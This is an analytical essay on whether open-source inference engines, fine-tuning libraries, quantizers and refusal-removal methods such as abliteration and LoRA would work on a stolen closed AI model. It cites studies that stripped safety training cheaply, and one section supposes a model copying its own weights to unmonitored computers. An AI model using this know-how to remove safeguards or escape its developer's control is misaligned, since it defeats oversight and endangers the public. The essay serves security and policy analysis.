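# Whether open-model tools and refusal-removal methods would work as well on a stolen AI model

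## What a stolen model consists of and what the open tools do

An AI language model is a set of files. Some developers publish these files, and volunteers and companies have written a lot of free software that can run published models on rented or privately owned hardware, train them further, compress them, or stop them from refusing requests. Other developers keep the files on their own servers and sell access. Someone who stole those files could try the free software on them. Whether it would work as well as it does on published models depends on which files the thief took, how closely the stolen model resembles published ones, and how many people can work on it.

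### The parts of a model

The weights are the numbers a model learned in training. A leading model has hundreds of billions of them or more, stored in files as large tables called tensors. The architecture is the sequence of calculations that turns an input and the weights into an output. It specifies which tables to multiply, in what order, and what to do to each result before the next step. The architecture is written as program code. A file of weights need not include that code, and the weights cannot run without it.

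The two remaining pieces, the tokenizer and the configuration file, are smaller. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words (about four tokens to every three words), and gives each one a number, because the model calculates only with numbers. The weights include a table with an unlabeled row for every token, so someone who has the table but not the tokenizer can count the tokens without knowing what text each stands for. The configuration file lists the architecture's settings, such as the number of layers, and usually names the architecture so that software can pick the right code. Some of these settings can be worked out from the sizes of the tables in the weights, but others cannot, such as the constants a model uses to keep track of word order.

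RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted only two things a thief would need besides the weights. The first is computing power to run the model, which it estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The second is the architecture, which RAND thought "might be inferred from the structure of the weights". RAND also considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is far less information, which an engineer could memorise, and many more employees have to know it.

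A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), makes the stronger claim that a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", which the thief can run and fine-tune without further research and development. But the report treats architectural designs as a separate asset, which a company might guard more or less closely than its weights, so a thief could well get the weights without the design. A footnote adds that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. "Immediate" is fair if it means that nobody has to repeat the research, but it leaves out the engineering, which could be trivial or could take a skilled team some time, depending on the model.

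### Release, leak and private theft

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose weights are publicly available to download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service, so it can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model. For example, OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update of its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because copies remain on the machines of people who have downloaded it. When the paper was written, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

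Developers of open-weight models often don't disclose the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of model downloads, found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Most people who use the open tools today therefore work without their model's training data, and a thief who took the weights but not the data would be no worse off.

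Weights can leave a developer's sole possession in three ways, which differ in who can use and improve the model. For this question, that matters more than the legal differences. In a public release, anyone can obtain the weights and work on them openly, usually with the developer's documentation and often with its help. In a leak, somebody posts the weights where anyone can download them, without the owner's permission. As many people could then work on them as after a public release, though some will hold back because they have no licence or have a business to lose. RAND counted one known case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In a private theft, one group takes a closed model's weights and keeps them. Only that group can use the model, and only its members or people it trusts can improve it.

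A private theft can become a leak at any time, if the thieves post the files or someone steals the files from them, and a leak can't be undone. A thief who wants help from strangers has to give up exclusive possession of the model, at least if the strangers need the weights to help.

### Four kinds of tool

An inference engine is software that runs a trained model. It loads the weights, carries out the architecture's calculations and returns text. vLLM and SGLang are built for data centres, where they answer many users at once. llama.cpp is the usual choice on personal computers.

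A fine-tuning library trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, to teach it a subject, a style or a task. Axolotl, Unsloth and LlamaFactory are widely used.

A quantizer stores each weight in fewer bits, so the model needs less memory, though its answers may get worse. For example, 1.6 trillion weights take up 3.2 terabytes at sixteen bits each and 0.8 terabytes at four.

Refusal removal changes a model's weights so that it stops declining requests. People can do it by fine-tuning the model or by editing the weights directly, which is known as abliteration (from "ablation" and "obliteration"). CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in 2026 that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, returned more than 8,000 results. The number of listings does not show how well the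 method worked on each model.

Many of these tools rely on Transformers, a free library maintained by Hugging Face that contains the architecture code for hundreds of model families. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), which announces the library's fifth version, explains that engines such as vLLM and SGLang can use the library's code directly, so a model becomes available in them as soon as someone adds it to Transformers. Fine-tuning libraries also take their model definitions from Transformers. The library's documentation, Hugging Face's *Transformers*, says that once the library supports a model's definition, the model will be compatible with most training frameworks and inference engines. A single well-written implementation can therefore make a model work with most of these tools, though not necessarily at full speed, because Hugging Face leaves specialised optimisation to the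 dedicated engines.

### What "equally well" could mean

A released model benefits from three kinds of work. **General tools** are the software and published methods that people developed for many models before this one came out. **Porting** is writing the code that lets a general tool handle an architecture it does not yet support. **Model-specific work** is the fine-tuned versions, compressed copies, merges (which blend the weights of several models) and bug fixes that people make for one model.

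The claim that the tools would work equally well on a stolen model can mean three things. The weakest version is that an engine would load the model and produce correct text, which depends on general tools and porting. A stronger version is that the model would run as fast and as cheaply as a released one. The strongest is that its holder would have the same range of adapted versions to choose from. The last two depend on how much work people put in after the model is out, so a stolen model could match a released one in the first sense and fall far short in the others.

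DeepSeek V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, received all three sorts of help within a few months. DeepSeek published it in two sizes on 24 April 2026 (Hugging Face, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for any one token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both can take in up to a million tokens at a time.

The general tools vLLM and SGLang already ran many other models, and their code for loading weights, queueing requests and splitting a model across several chips could be reused.

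vLLM and SGLang could not run V4 without changes, because DeepSeek had altered the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. The vLLM team had to implement the new design, including a new arrangement for the model's working memory, and described its work as an initial release with more optimisation under way. SGLang's developers had a version ready on launch day, with support for further training in a companion program called Miles. *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, describes systems built specifically for V4's attention, the unusual connections between its layers and its four-bit weights. Such code takes time to write, so DeepSeek presumably gave the developers details in advance, which a thief could hardly expect from the company that owned the stolen model.

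Developers then made V4 itself run faster. According to a post on the PyTorch website, SGLang produced about 2,200 tokens per second per chip with V4-Pro at launch, on a public benchmark using Nvidia's GB300 hardware. By June it produced about 11,200 at a comparable speed for each user. The developers did this without retraining the model, by combining calculation steps, compressing the working memory further and fixing bugs. The same hardware can therefore do the work at roughly a fifth of the cost.

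Some faults in the open tools were fixed after users ran into them. Luu writes in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that vLLM's May 2026 release badly slowed DeepSeek V4 on one type of Nvidia hardware and broke a different model on another. The project had no end-to-end tests of these models on those chips, so the faults reached users, and the developers shipped two emergency patches within days. vLLM now tests a selection of models every night, including V4. A stolen model that only one group has could not be included in those tests, so a fault that affected only that model would remain until the group found it.

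There is no sharp line between porting and model-specific work. Most of the speed gained between April and June probably depends on V4's architecture rather than its particular weights, in which case another model of the same design would benefit from it too. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* describes one such model, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, as DeepSeek-like at a scale of one trillion weights. Much of the porting for a model like that is done before it appears. But even a model from the same family can need new work. DeepSeek's next version, V4.1, changed how the model stores and looks up earlier text, and SGLang's developers had to write support for it again, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026).

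### The scale of the open tools

In July 2026 vLLM's developers said it supported more than 1,000 model architectures and more than 600 types of AI chip (Luu). They also reported over 5.6 million installations a month, by people and automated systems, and 1,918 code changes in June alone. Transformers supported over 400 architectures in December 2025, up from 40 five years earlier, and Hugging Face reported more than three million installations a day. The two projects presumably count architectures differently. Either count makes it more likely that a stolen model resembles something the tools already handle. But the counts include only architectures that somebody was willing to show in public code, so they are weak evidence about designs that companies have kept secret.

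The output of model-specific work is just as large. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than two million public models on its site in 2025. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* reports that the number of public model repositories (a repository is one model's page and files) rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026. The most common starting point is Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, but TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin* notes that Hugging Face's report of 14 August counted 151,448. Hugging Face counts only models on its own site, and Alibaba runs another, which may explain part of the gap. The Hugging Face count was growing by 180 to 210 repositories a day through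 July, according to the report as quoted by Constellation Research.

Very little of this comes from the developers of the original models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes a new layer of organisations between developers and users that compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. One of them, Unsloth, was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August count, after Qwen and Google. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short second-hand summary of Hugging Face's August report, gives 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into the format that llama.cpp uses, of which Qwen's own team published 54. It also reports that 85.6% of all models on the site have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, so the number of repositories is a poor guide to how much of this work anyone uses.

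## Three views of what a thief gains from the open tools

A thief could download vLLM or Transformers as easily as anyone else, but could not download a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model that nobody else has. Writers on AI security and open weights suggest three answers to how much that matters. The first is that the general tools are enough. The second is that people get far less out of a model when only a few of them can work on it. The third is that anyone able to steal a leading model can manage without the tools or the extra people. Nobody seems to have published any of these arguments in full, so this section reconstructs them from parts published mostly in debates about other questions, such as whether governments should restrict open-weight models.

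### View one: the tools are already out

1. Programmers wrote the open tools for models that came out earlier. The tools are free and run offline, so nobody can take them back.
2. The tools fit whole classes of models. An inference engine that supports an architecture will run any weights of that architecture, and fine-tuning and quantization work on weights in general.
3. Leading closed models belong to those classes, or come close enough that a competent engineer could port the tools.
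4. So a developer that keeps its next model closed withholds the model but not the tools, and a thief who gets the weights can use the general tools as well as if the developer had published them.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, comes closest to the first and last steps. Writing about the regulation of open models, he argues that restricting their distribution does not fix the deeper weakness that a little fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards. He also notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run quantized models on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can monitor them. One experiment he cites gives view one particular support. Researchers broke the safety training of an open model, Llama-2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Doing this through OpenAI's service took only ten examples and cost less than $0.20. The researchers never had the closed model's weights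 and relied on OpenAI's own fine-tuning software, so the result is evidence that the method carries over, but it does not show that free software could have loaded the model.

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues address the second step in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023). They assume that the code for running and fine-tuning a model usually comes with the weights or is "straightforward to implement". They also list ways to make fine-tuning more efficient that any holder of a model can use. One is LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the quantity to be trained about ten-thousandfold and seemed to perform as well as full fine-tuning. GPT-3 was a closed model, so one of the early tests of a method now available in open libraries used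 weights that were never released to the public. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review, found that developers of closed models often adopt techniques from open ones, and that improvements in closed systems often inform open research.

On this view, the safeguards would not stop a thief for long. Sella Nevo, an author of the RAND report, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*) that a company's monitoring no longer matters once someone else runs the model, and that fine-tuning can remove the refusals trained into it. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data.

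The third step is the weakest because it depends on how closed models are designed, which outsiders mostly can't check. Even if that step is correct, the conclusion applies only to the general tools.

### View two: the work needs many people

1. A released model becomes useful to so many people largely through model-specific work, most of it by people other than the developer.
2. That work depends on open sharing. People download the weights, post improved versions and build on each other's.
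3. Nobody can share a stolen model in this way. A thief who keeps the weights gets no outside help, and one who posts them gives up exclusive possession. Even then, the websites and companies that handle released models have legal reasons to stay away.
4. So people will make far less from a stolen model than from a released one, even if the same general tools work on both.

The published support for this comes from released models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that once somebody has fine-tuned a model for harmful use, others can pass the result on, so one modification can reach many users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards themselves. They can instead use a model that someone else has modified. Casper and colleagues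 report that open models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution in several countries.

People can also divide the work. Chan and colleagues describe combining a model fine-tuned for a language with one fine-tuned for a task, which produces a model that can do the task in that language. Each contributor pays to fine-tune only one model. A thief working alone can combine models too, but has to pay for all the fine-tuning.

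The third step's appeal to legal risk is weaker. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, attributes the spread of customised versions of Meta's Llama to open weights. One example it gives is badLlama, which has none of the original's safeguards and plausibly breaches Meta's licence. So legal risk does not stop all work of this kind.

The third step also treats private theft and leaks as the same situation. When a stolen model is kept private, there is almost by definition no outside work on it, but whether people work openly on a leaked model has to be checked. View two is therefore much safer as a claim about private theft than about leaks.

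### Why anyone would steal weights

How much working alone matters to a thief depends on the motive for the theft. Banerjee goes through the possible motives in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog essay that he says he dictated in seven minutes and polished for an hour. The essay offers reasoning rather than evidence.

Banerjee thinks a thief might remove the safeguards and use the model for something like mass surveillance or weapons development. Other thieves might sell the weights to a state, or publish them because they believe in open software. A thief might also want an unreleased model to speed up their own AI research. Banerjee's example is a model that makes such research five times faster, which could let a lagging country overtake the leader. He also thinks the thief could be the model itself, copying its weights to computers that its developer does not monitor.

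He mostly rejects two other motives. A state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to the public, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI. If the stolen model were unreleased and good enough to sell, its owner could release it and undercut the thief. A rival also wouldn't learn much from the weights about how to build such a model, because they reveal little beyond the architecture. A reader replied that even the architecture would be harder to recover from a bare list of numbers than from a file that preserves the model's structure. Banerjee adds that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the company's technical secrets as well. That would considerably strengthen the first view, since a thief who also has the architecture code has little left to port.

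Banerjee imagines that another state might pay $100 million or more for the weights, and then gives three reasons to doubt it:

- Open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind, so a buyer could wait and download something similar.
- The buyer could not make money from a public service any more than the thief could.
- The buyer would learn little about how to build the next model.

The first doubt depends on the size of the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says it has been about six months for several years, while Casper and colleagues cite estimates of six to twelve months. A gap that long is worth something to a country in a race, but it is hard to reconcile with Nevo's 2024 judgement that a theft might give "years of advantage". Nevo also said that the gap matters less if the thief wants to do something terrible with the model. A model that can help with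 an attack can still do so after a better one comes out.

Underground prices support the second doubt. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times story, reports that Google's researchers found criminals selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription costs $6, and some sellers promise a free replacement if the company blocks the account. Somebody running a stolen copy would have to compete with those prices while paying for chips. The stolen copy's one advantage would be that its users could escape the developer's filters and monitoring. Some criminals would presumably pay extra for this, but probably not enough to support a service on the scale of OpenAI's.

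### The thief's dilemma

Most of these motives depend on other people not having the model. A thief who posts the weights can no longer sell them, and a country that stole a model to get ahead in research would give its rivals the same model by posting it. But a thief who keeps the weights private misses out on the model-specific work that other people would have done with them. Nobody seems to have described this dilemma in full, though Banerjee describes several parts of it.

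Publishing a stolen model could expose the theft. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to do it because exposure would harm them diplomatically. If a thief posted the weights or sold public access, the developer could find out whether the model was its own, for instance by trying a secret phrase that it had trained the model to answer in a peculiar way. Casper and colleagues describe other methods, including marks hidden in the weights and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, though they say that marks that survive tampering are still hard to make unnoticeable. These methods identify the model but not the thief, so a state that posted the weights anonymously might avoid some of the diplomatic harm.

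The dilemma doesn't apply to every thief. Someone who steals a model in order to publish it loses nothing by publishing. Someone who wants it for an attack may not need exclusive possession either, although posting the weights would alert the developer and the police. A thief could also compromise by sharing the weights with a few trusted people, or by asking for help with only the architecture code, which doesn't require sharing the weights. Either approach would bring in fewer people than a public release, but someone who helps could still reveal the theft.

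A thief can also keep the weights while they are valuable and post them later. By then, open models may have caught up, so volunteers would probably do less work on the stolen model than if it had leaked on the day of the theft.

### View three: a capable thief needs neither

1. The people most able to steal a leading model's weights work for a state agency or a rival laboratory.
2. Such an organisation has engineers who train and run large models, with its own software and chips.
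3. These engineers can write any missing architecture code, remove the refusals and adapt the model to the organisation's purposes.
4. So neither the open tools nor the work of volunteers makes much difference to what a likely thief can do.

Nevo is the main source for the third step. He told Rodriguez and Harris that a thief might lack the exact architecture and would need some understanding of machine learning, but that these were "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. But he was comparing them with a training cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and a small fraction of that could still be more than a small group can afford.

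Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk of malicious use lies mainly with well-resourced actors. If that is right, the thieves who most need free software are the least able to use it on a leading model. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which releases large open models and so has an interest in this conclusion. The point about computing power is sound, but the barrier isn't absolute. LB.ua reports that criminals and state-linked groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the victims' expense.

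Rival laboratories fit the second step best. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six China-based AI firms of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so if the agencies are right, these firms already have the staff and software to train models, and a strong interest in their competitors' work. Distillation doesn't require stealing weights, and the accusation is not evidence that any of the six has stolen them.

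State agencies are a less certain case, because breaking into a network and running a very large model are different skills. An intelligence service could be excellent at the first and still need to hire people for the second. A disgruntled employee might copy the files while acting alone. Banerjee thinks weak attackers are very unlikely to steal leading models unless AI makes attack far easier than defence, and he worries more about states in any case. View three relies on this judgement, so it would not cover all the likely thieves if weak attackers could steal weights.

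The meaning of "its own software" is also somewhat unclear. If developers of closed models often borrow techniques from open ones, a rival laboratory's private tools probably include many techniques that were first developed in public. The laboratory would not have to wait for help with a stolen model, but it might have been slower without the open tools.

### Where the views conflict

Views one and two are mostly compatible, because the first is about the usefulness of the tools to one holder and the second is about the total across all holders. Suppose each holder gets a benefit *g* from the general tools and a further benefit *s* from model-specific work by other people, so the total for *n* holders is *n* × (*g* + *s*). View one is that *g* is the same for a stolen model as for a released one. View two is that the total is much smaller for a stolen model, because *n* is small and there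 are few other people to produce *s*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 10 and *s* is 2. A released model with a million holders then yields 12 million units of benefit, and a model held by one thief yields 10. The thief gets five-sixths of the benefit that each user of the released model gets but almost none of the total, so both views are correct in this example.

Chan and colleagues make a related distinction about fine-tuning research. Some research makes fine-tuning cheaper for whoever does it, which helps one person with the model as much as anyone. Other research lets people share the cost or combine their results, which helps only if several of them have the model.

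The right measure of a model's usefulness depends on the harm. For an attack that one group could carry out, the measure is how useful the model is to that group, regardless of how many others have it. For harms that many people commit separately, it is closer to the model's total usefulness to everyone who has it. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A closed image model held by one intelligence service would be unlikely to have that effect.

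The distinction also makes the first view a poor argument that publishing a model would be harmless. Keeping a model closed does not take the tools away from a thief, but publishing it would raise the number of people who have it from perhaps one to millions.

The size of *s* is still disputed. If other people's work adds little for each holder, a lone thief is nearly as well off as someone who downloaded a released model. If it adds a lot, the thief is worse off even as a single user, and the tools would not work equally well in the stronger sense of letting the thief run the model as cheaply or choose from as many adapted versions. The fivefold speed gain that developers found for DeepSeek V4 suggests that *s* can be large. But a thief could read about some of the methods involved and apply them to a stolen model, although the finished files would be no use for a model with different weights.

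The third view is compatible with the other two. It adds that a capable thief can do enough of the model-specific work alone to make up for the lack of volunteers. If this is true of every likely thief, the open tools make little difference to the danger from theft, and protection depends mostly on guarding the weights. If it is true only of the most capable thieves, the tools matter for everyone else who might get hold of a model.

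The disagreements that remain are about facts:

- Do fine-tuning libraries and quantizers work on any weights of a supported architecture, or does each model need its own adjustments?
- How closely do closed models resemble the ones that open engines already run, and how much work would the differences take?
- Does refusal removal that succeeds on one model succeed on another, and how many of a closed model's safeguards are in the weights at all?
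- When models have leaked, did people work on them openly, and as much as on released ones?
- How much of the model-specific work can one group do for itself, and do the groups able to steal a leading model also have the engineers and chips to do it?

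## Whether fine-tuning libraries and quantizers depend on the model

A fine-tuning library or a quantizer might work on a stolen model immediately or only after somebody writes new code, depending on what it needs besides the weights. Some operations use only the weights, which are tables of numbers. Others also need the names and roles of the layers to match each table to its step in the calculation. The most demanding operations need a working forward pass, which is a complete run of the model from input text to predicted next token.

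| What the tool needs | What people can do with it |
|---|---|
| Only the tables of numbers | Round the weights to fewer bits; average two models whose tables have the same shapes |
| The names and roles of the layers | Keep sensitive layers at higher precision; add a finished set of changes to the right tables; convert the weights to another engine's file format |
| A working forward pass | Quantize with calibration (GPTQ, AWQ); fine-tune, with or without LoRA; find the direction that abliteration deletes |

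A forward pass requires the architecture code, the tokenizer and the right settings, so anyone who has all three can already use the model. Layer names are easier to get, because weight files usually store a name with each table. If a thief's copy had no names, an engineer could match many of the tables by shape, but tables of the same shape can have different roles.

Fine-tuning also requires a backward calculation, which finds how a small change in each weight would alter the error in the model's predictions. PyTorch, the framework behind most of these tools, can derive this calculation automatically from ordinary code for running the model. But inference engines get much of their speed from specially written routines that often have no backward version, so someone who has ported a model to an engine may still have work to do before training it.

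### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains only a small correction. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write it as

W' = W + BA

W is one of the model's tables, with *d* rows and *k* columns. B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. *r*, called the rank, is small. A reduces the layer's input to *r* numbers, and B expands those into a correction to the layer's output. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

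For a table of *d* × *k* weights, the correction, or adapter, contains *r* × (*d* + *k*) numbers, where *r* is its rank (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). A table of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67.1 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% as many. The ten-thousandfold reduction on GPT-3 was larger because Hu and colleagues used a rank of four and adapted two tables in each layer.

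Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only a simple, low-rank change to each table, however complicated the table is. Their experiments supported this. On GPT-3, corrections of rank one or two were enough for the tasks they tried, although the rank could have been as high as 12,288. They expected harder tasks to need a higher rank.

LoRA also saves memory. The usual training software keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, and with LoRA it keeps them only for the adapter. This cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Almost all of the remaining memory holds the model itself, since 175 billion weights at two bytes each take up 350 gigabytes. LoRA can't reduce the memory needed to hold the model, which becomes the main obstacle with larger models.

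The formula doesn't refer to any particular model. Hu and colleagues wrote that the principle applies to "any dense layers in deep learning models", meaning layers that multiply their input by a table of weights, though they tested it only on the attention tables of language models. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), all the major frameworks support LoRA. *ALTO* (2026), a paper on scheduling LoRA training, calls it the standard method on both cloud platforms and local toolkits.

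*ALTO* also lists Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, among the services that offer LoRA-based fine-tuning. Most of OpenAI's models are closed, so LoRA presumably works on some recent closed models as well as on GPT-3. Like the cheap fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, this is evidence about the method but not about the free libraries.

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, published in 2023, is the best-known demonstration of what LoRA can do to a model's safeguards. It reports that researchers in an AI safety training programme undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-weight model with one GPU and less than $200, and that one engineer did most of the work. The modified model refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks, and its scores on two tests of general ability did not fall. The researchers counted refusals by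 searching the answers for typical phrases, which misses some refusals, but the drop was far too large to be explained by those misses.

The price was low because Llama 2-Chat barely fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip at one byte per weight, and the open libraries already supported it. A leading model in 2026 may be more than ten times as large.

### Quantization by plain rounding

The simplest quantizer divides the weights into groups and rounds each group to an evenly spaced grid. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the calculation for *N* bits as

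Q(w) = Δ × Round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(*N*−1)

The weight with the largest absolute value in the group determines Δ, the distance between neighbouring grid points. Suppose a group contains the weights −0.80, 0.33, 0.14 and −0.04, and each is stored in four bits. Δ is then 0.80 / 8 = 0.10. The quantizer stores the integers −8, 3, 1 and 0 along with the scale of 0.10, and the engine multiplies the integers by the scale to get −0.80, 0.30, 0.10 and 0. This preserves the largest weight exactly but rounds the smallest to zero.

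An unusually large weight therefore makes the grid coarser for every other weight in its group. Smaller groups limit the damage, though each group needs its own scale, which takes up space. For a model with a trillion weights, the sizes are:

- At sixteen bits, each weight takes two bytes, so the model takes up 2 terabytes.
- At four bits, with one sixteen-bit scale for every 32 weights, each weight takes 4 + 16/32 = 4.5 bits. The model takes up about 563 gigabytes.

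This reduction lets a well-off hobbyist run a trillion-weight model. InfoQ (2025) quotes Awni Hannun, a developer who ran Moonshot's trillion-weight Kimi K2 Thinking on two Apple desktop computers. Each had 512 gigabytes of memory, according to the blogger Willison. At 4.5 bits per weight, the model would be slightly too large for one of these computers, and at sixteen bits it would not fit on both. Hannun's pair produced about 15 tokens per second, so an answer of 3,500 tokens took nearly four minutes. That is fast enough for one user willing to wait, but too slow for a service with many customers.

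Plain rounding needs no architecture code, so it would work on the weights of any model, including a stolen one of unknown design. It can reduce the model's quality, though. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) compared plain rounding with their own method on two families of open models, OPT from Meta and BLOOM from the research collaboration BigScience. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of next tokens a model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better.

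| Model | Sixteen bits | Four bits, plain rounding | Four bits, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 66 billion weights | 9.34 | 110 | 9.55 |
| OPT, 175 billion weights | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion weights | 8.11 | 8.37 | 8.21 |

Plain rounding hardly affected BLOOM, but it made the largest OPT model worse than an uncompressed OPT model with 13 billion weights, and it ruined the 66-billion-weight version. Frantar and colleagues found that many units in the early layers of the 66-billion-weight model were inactive, which they thought might make it harder to compress. The two OPT models in the table run on the same code, so software support for an architecture does not guarantee that every model built on it will compress equally well.

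These figures make plain rounding look worse than it needs to be, because Frantar and colleagues used one rounding grid for each whole row of a table. When they rounded an OPT model with 6.7 billion weights to three bits this way, its perplexity rose from 10.86 to about 5,800. Lin and colleagues rounded the same model to three bits in groups of 128 weights, and its perplexity was 23.54. That is still poor, but rounding in groups requires nothing except the tables.

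### Why better quantizers have to run the model

GPTQ and AWQ are calibrated methods. They run a sample of text through the model and use the results to decide how to round.

Frantar and colleagues start from the observation that a layer's output matters more than its individual weights. If X is the layer's input for the sample text and Ŵ is the rounded table, GPTQ looks for the Ŵ that minimises

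‖WX − ŴX‖²

GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and, after each step, adjusts those it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. The right adjustment depends on the inputs the layer receives. For example, if two inputs usually rise and fall together, an increase in one weight can offset a decrease in the other. Software can't tell from the weights alone which inputs vary together. To collect the inputs, it has to turn text into tokens and run them through all the earlier layers, which requires the architecture code.

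AWQ uses less information from the run. Lin and colleagues first tested whether a few of the weights matter much more than the rest. In the OPT model that plain rounding had taken to 23.54, they left 1% of the weights at sixteen bits and rounded the others to three. The outcome depended on how they chose the 1%:

- Random weights gave a perplexity of 24.23.
- The weights in the columns with the largest values gave 22.37.
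- The weights that multiplied the largest inputs gave 11.39, close to the original 10.86.

So it was nearly impossible to identify the important weights from the weights alone. AWQ finds them from the average size of each input, enlarges them before rounding so that they lose less precision, and shrinks the matching inputs by the same factor. The software usually builds that shrinking into the previous operation, so it must also identify which operation comes before each table. AWQ reached 11.39 too, without storing any weights at sixteen bits.

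Once the forward pass works, GPTQ and AWQ need neither the training data nor a backward calculation. Frantar and colleagues used randomly chosen passages from web pages for GPTQ, and AWQ also needs only a small sample. GPTQ loads one block of layers at a time, so it can compress a model on hardware that could not hold the original. It compressed the 175-billion-weight OPT model in about four hours on a single chip.

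OPT and BLOOM use all their weights for every token, whereas many of the largest open models are now mixtures of experts. Many layers in these models contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.5 has 384 experts in a layer and uses eight at a time. If Frantar and colleagues' sample of about 262,000 tokens were spread evenly, each expert would receive only about 5,500 of them, and a rarely chosen expert would receive far fewer. Calibrating such a model well probably requires more text and checking the rarely chosen experts, so the results for OPT and BLOOM are a poor guide to how much quality it would lose when quantized.

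Some developers have made the problem less pressing by publishing their models at four bits. Hannun reported "no loss in quality" for Kimi K2 Thinking, and explained that Moonshot had trained it with four-bit rounding in mind. He ran the model in the format Moonshot released, so he was not comparing it with a sixteen-bit version. A closed developer might also store the copy that serves its customers at reduced precision. A thief who took that copy would have less need of a quantizer, but would need an engine that supports the storage format.

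### Fine-tuning models with a trillion weights

A mixture-of-experts model uses few of its weights for any one token, so each token takes relatively little computation. The model still needs memory for all its weights, because the next token may need different experts. Fireworks AI, which sells model hosting and training, explains that LoRA on the trillion-weight Kimi K2.5 trains only the adapter but still requires the whole original model in memory. At sixteen bits, the experts alone fill most of an eight-chip server's memory before training starts.

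At the ratio Hu and colleagues reported for GPT-3, training all the weights of a trillion-weight model would take about 7 terabytes of memory, which is why Fireworks AI describes full training as a job for a cluster. LoRA at sixteen bits would need a little over 2 terabytes. LoRA on top of a four-bit model would need roughly 563 gigabytes plus working space, which one good server can provide. LoRA works on a compressed model because the software can multiply the input by the compressed W and by the uncompressed adapter separately, then add the results.

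Workshop Labs, a small company, has done this on a single server. One of its developers, addiefoote8, wrote on a programmers' forum that the team had wanted to train Kimi K2 Thinking but decided that Hugging Face's software "would be messy to work with". They added the model to PrimeRL, an existing training program, and checked their version against Moonshot's own service. Training first ran at 125 tokens per second on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and reached 6,660 after the team changed how it divided the experts among the chips and made other optimisations.

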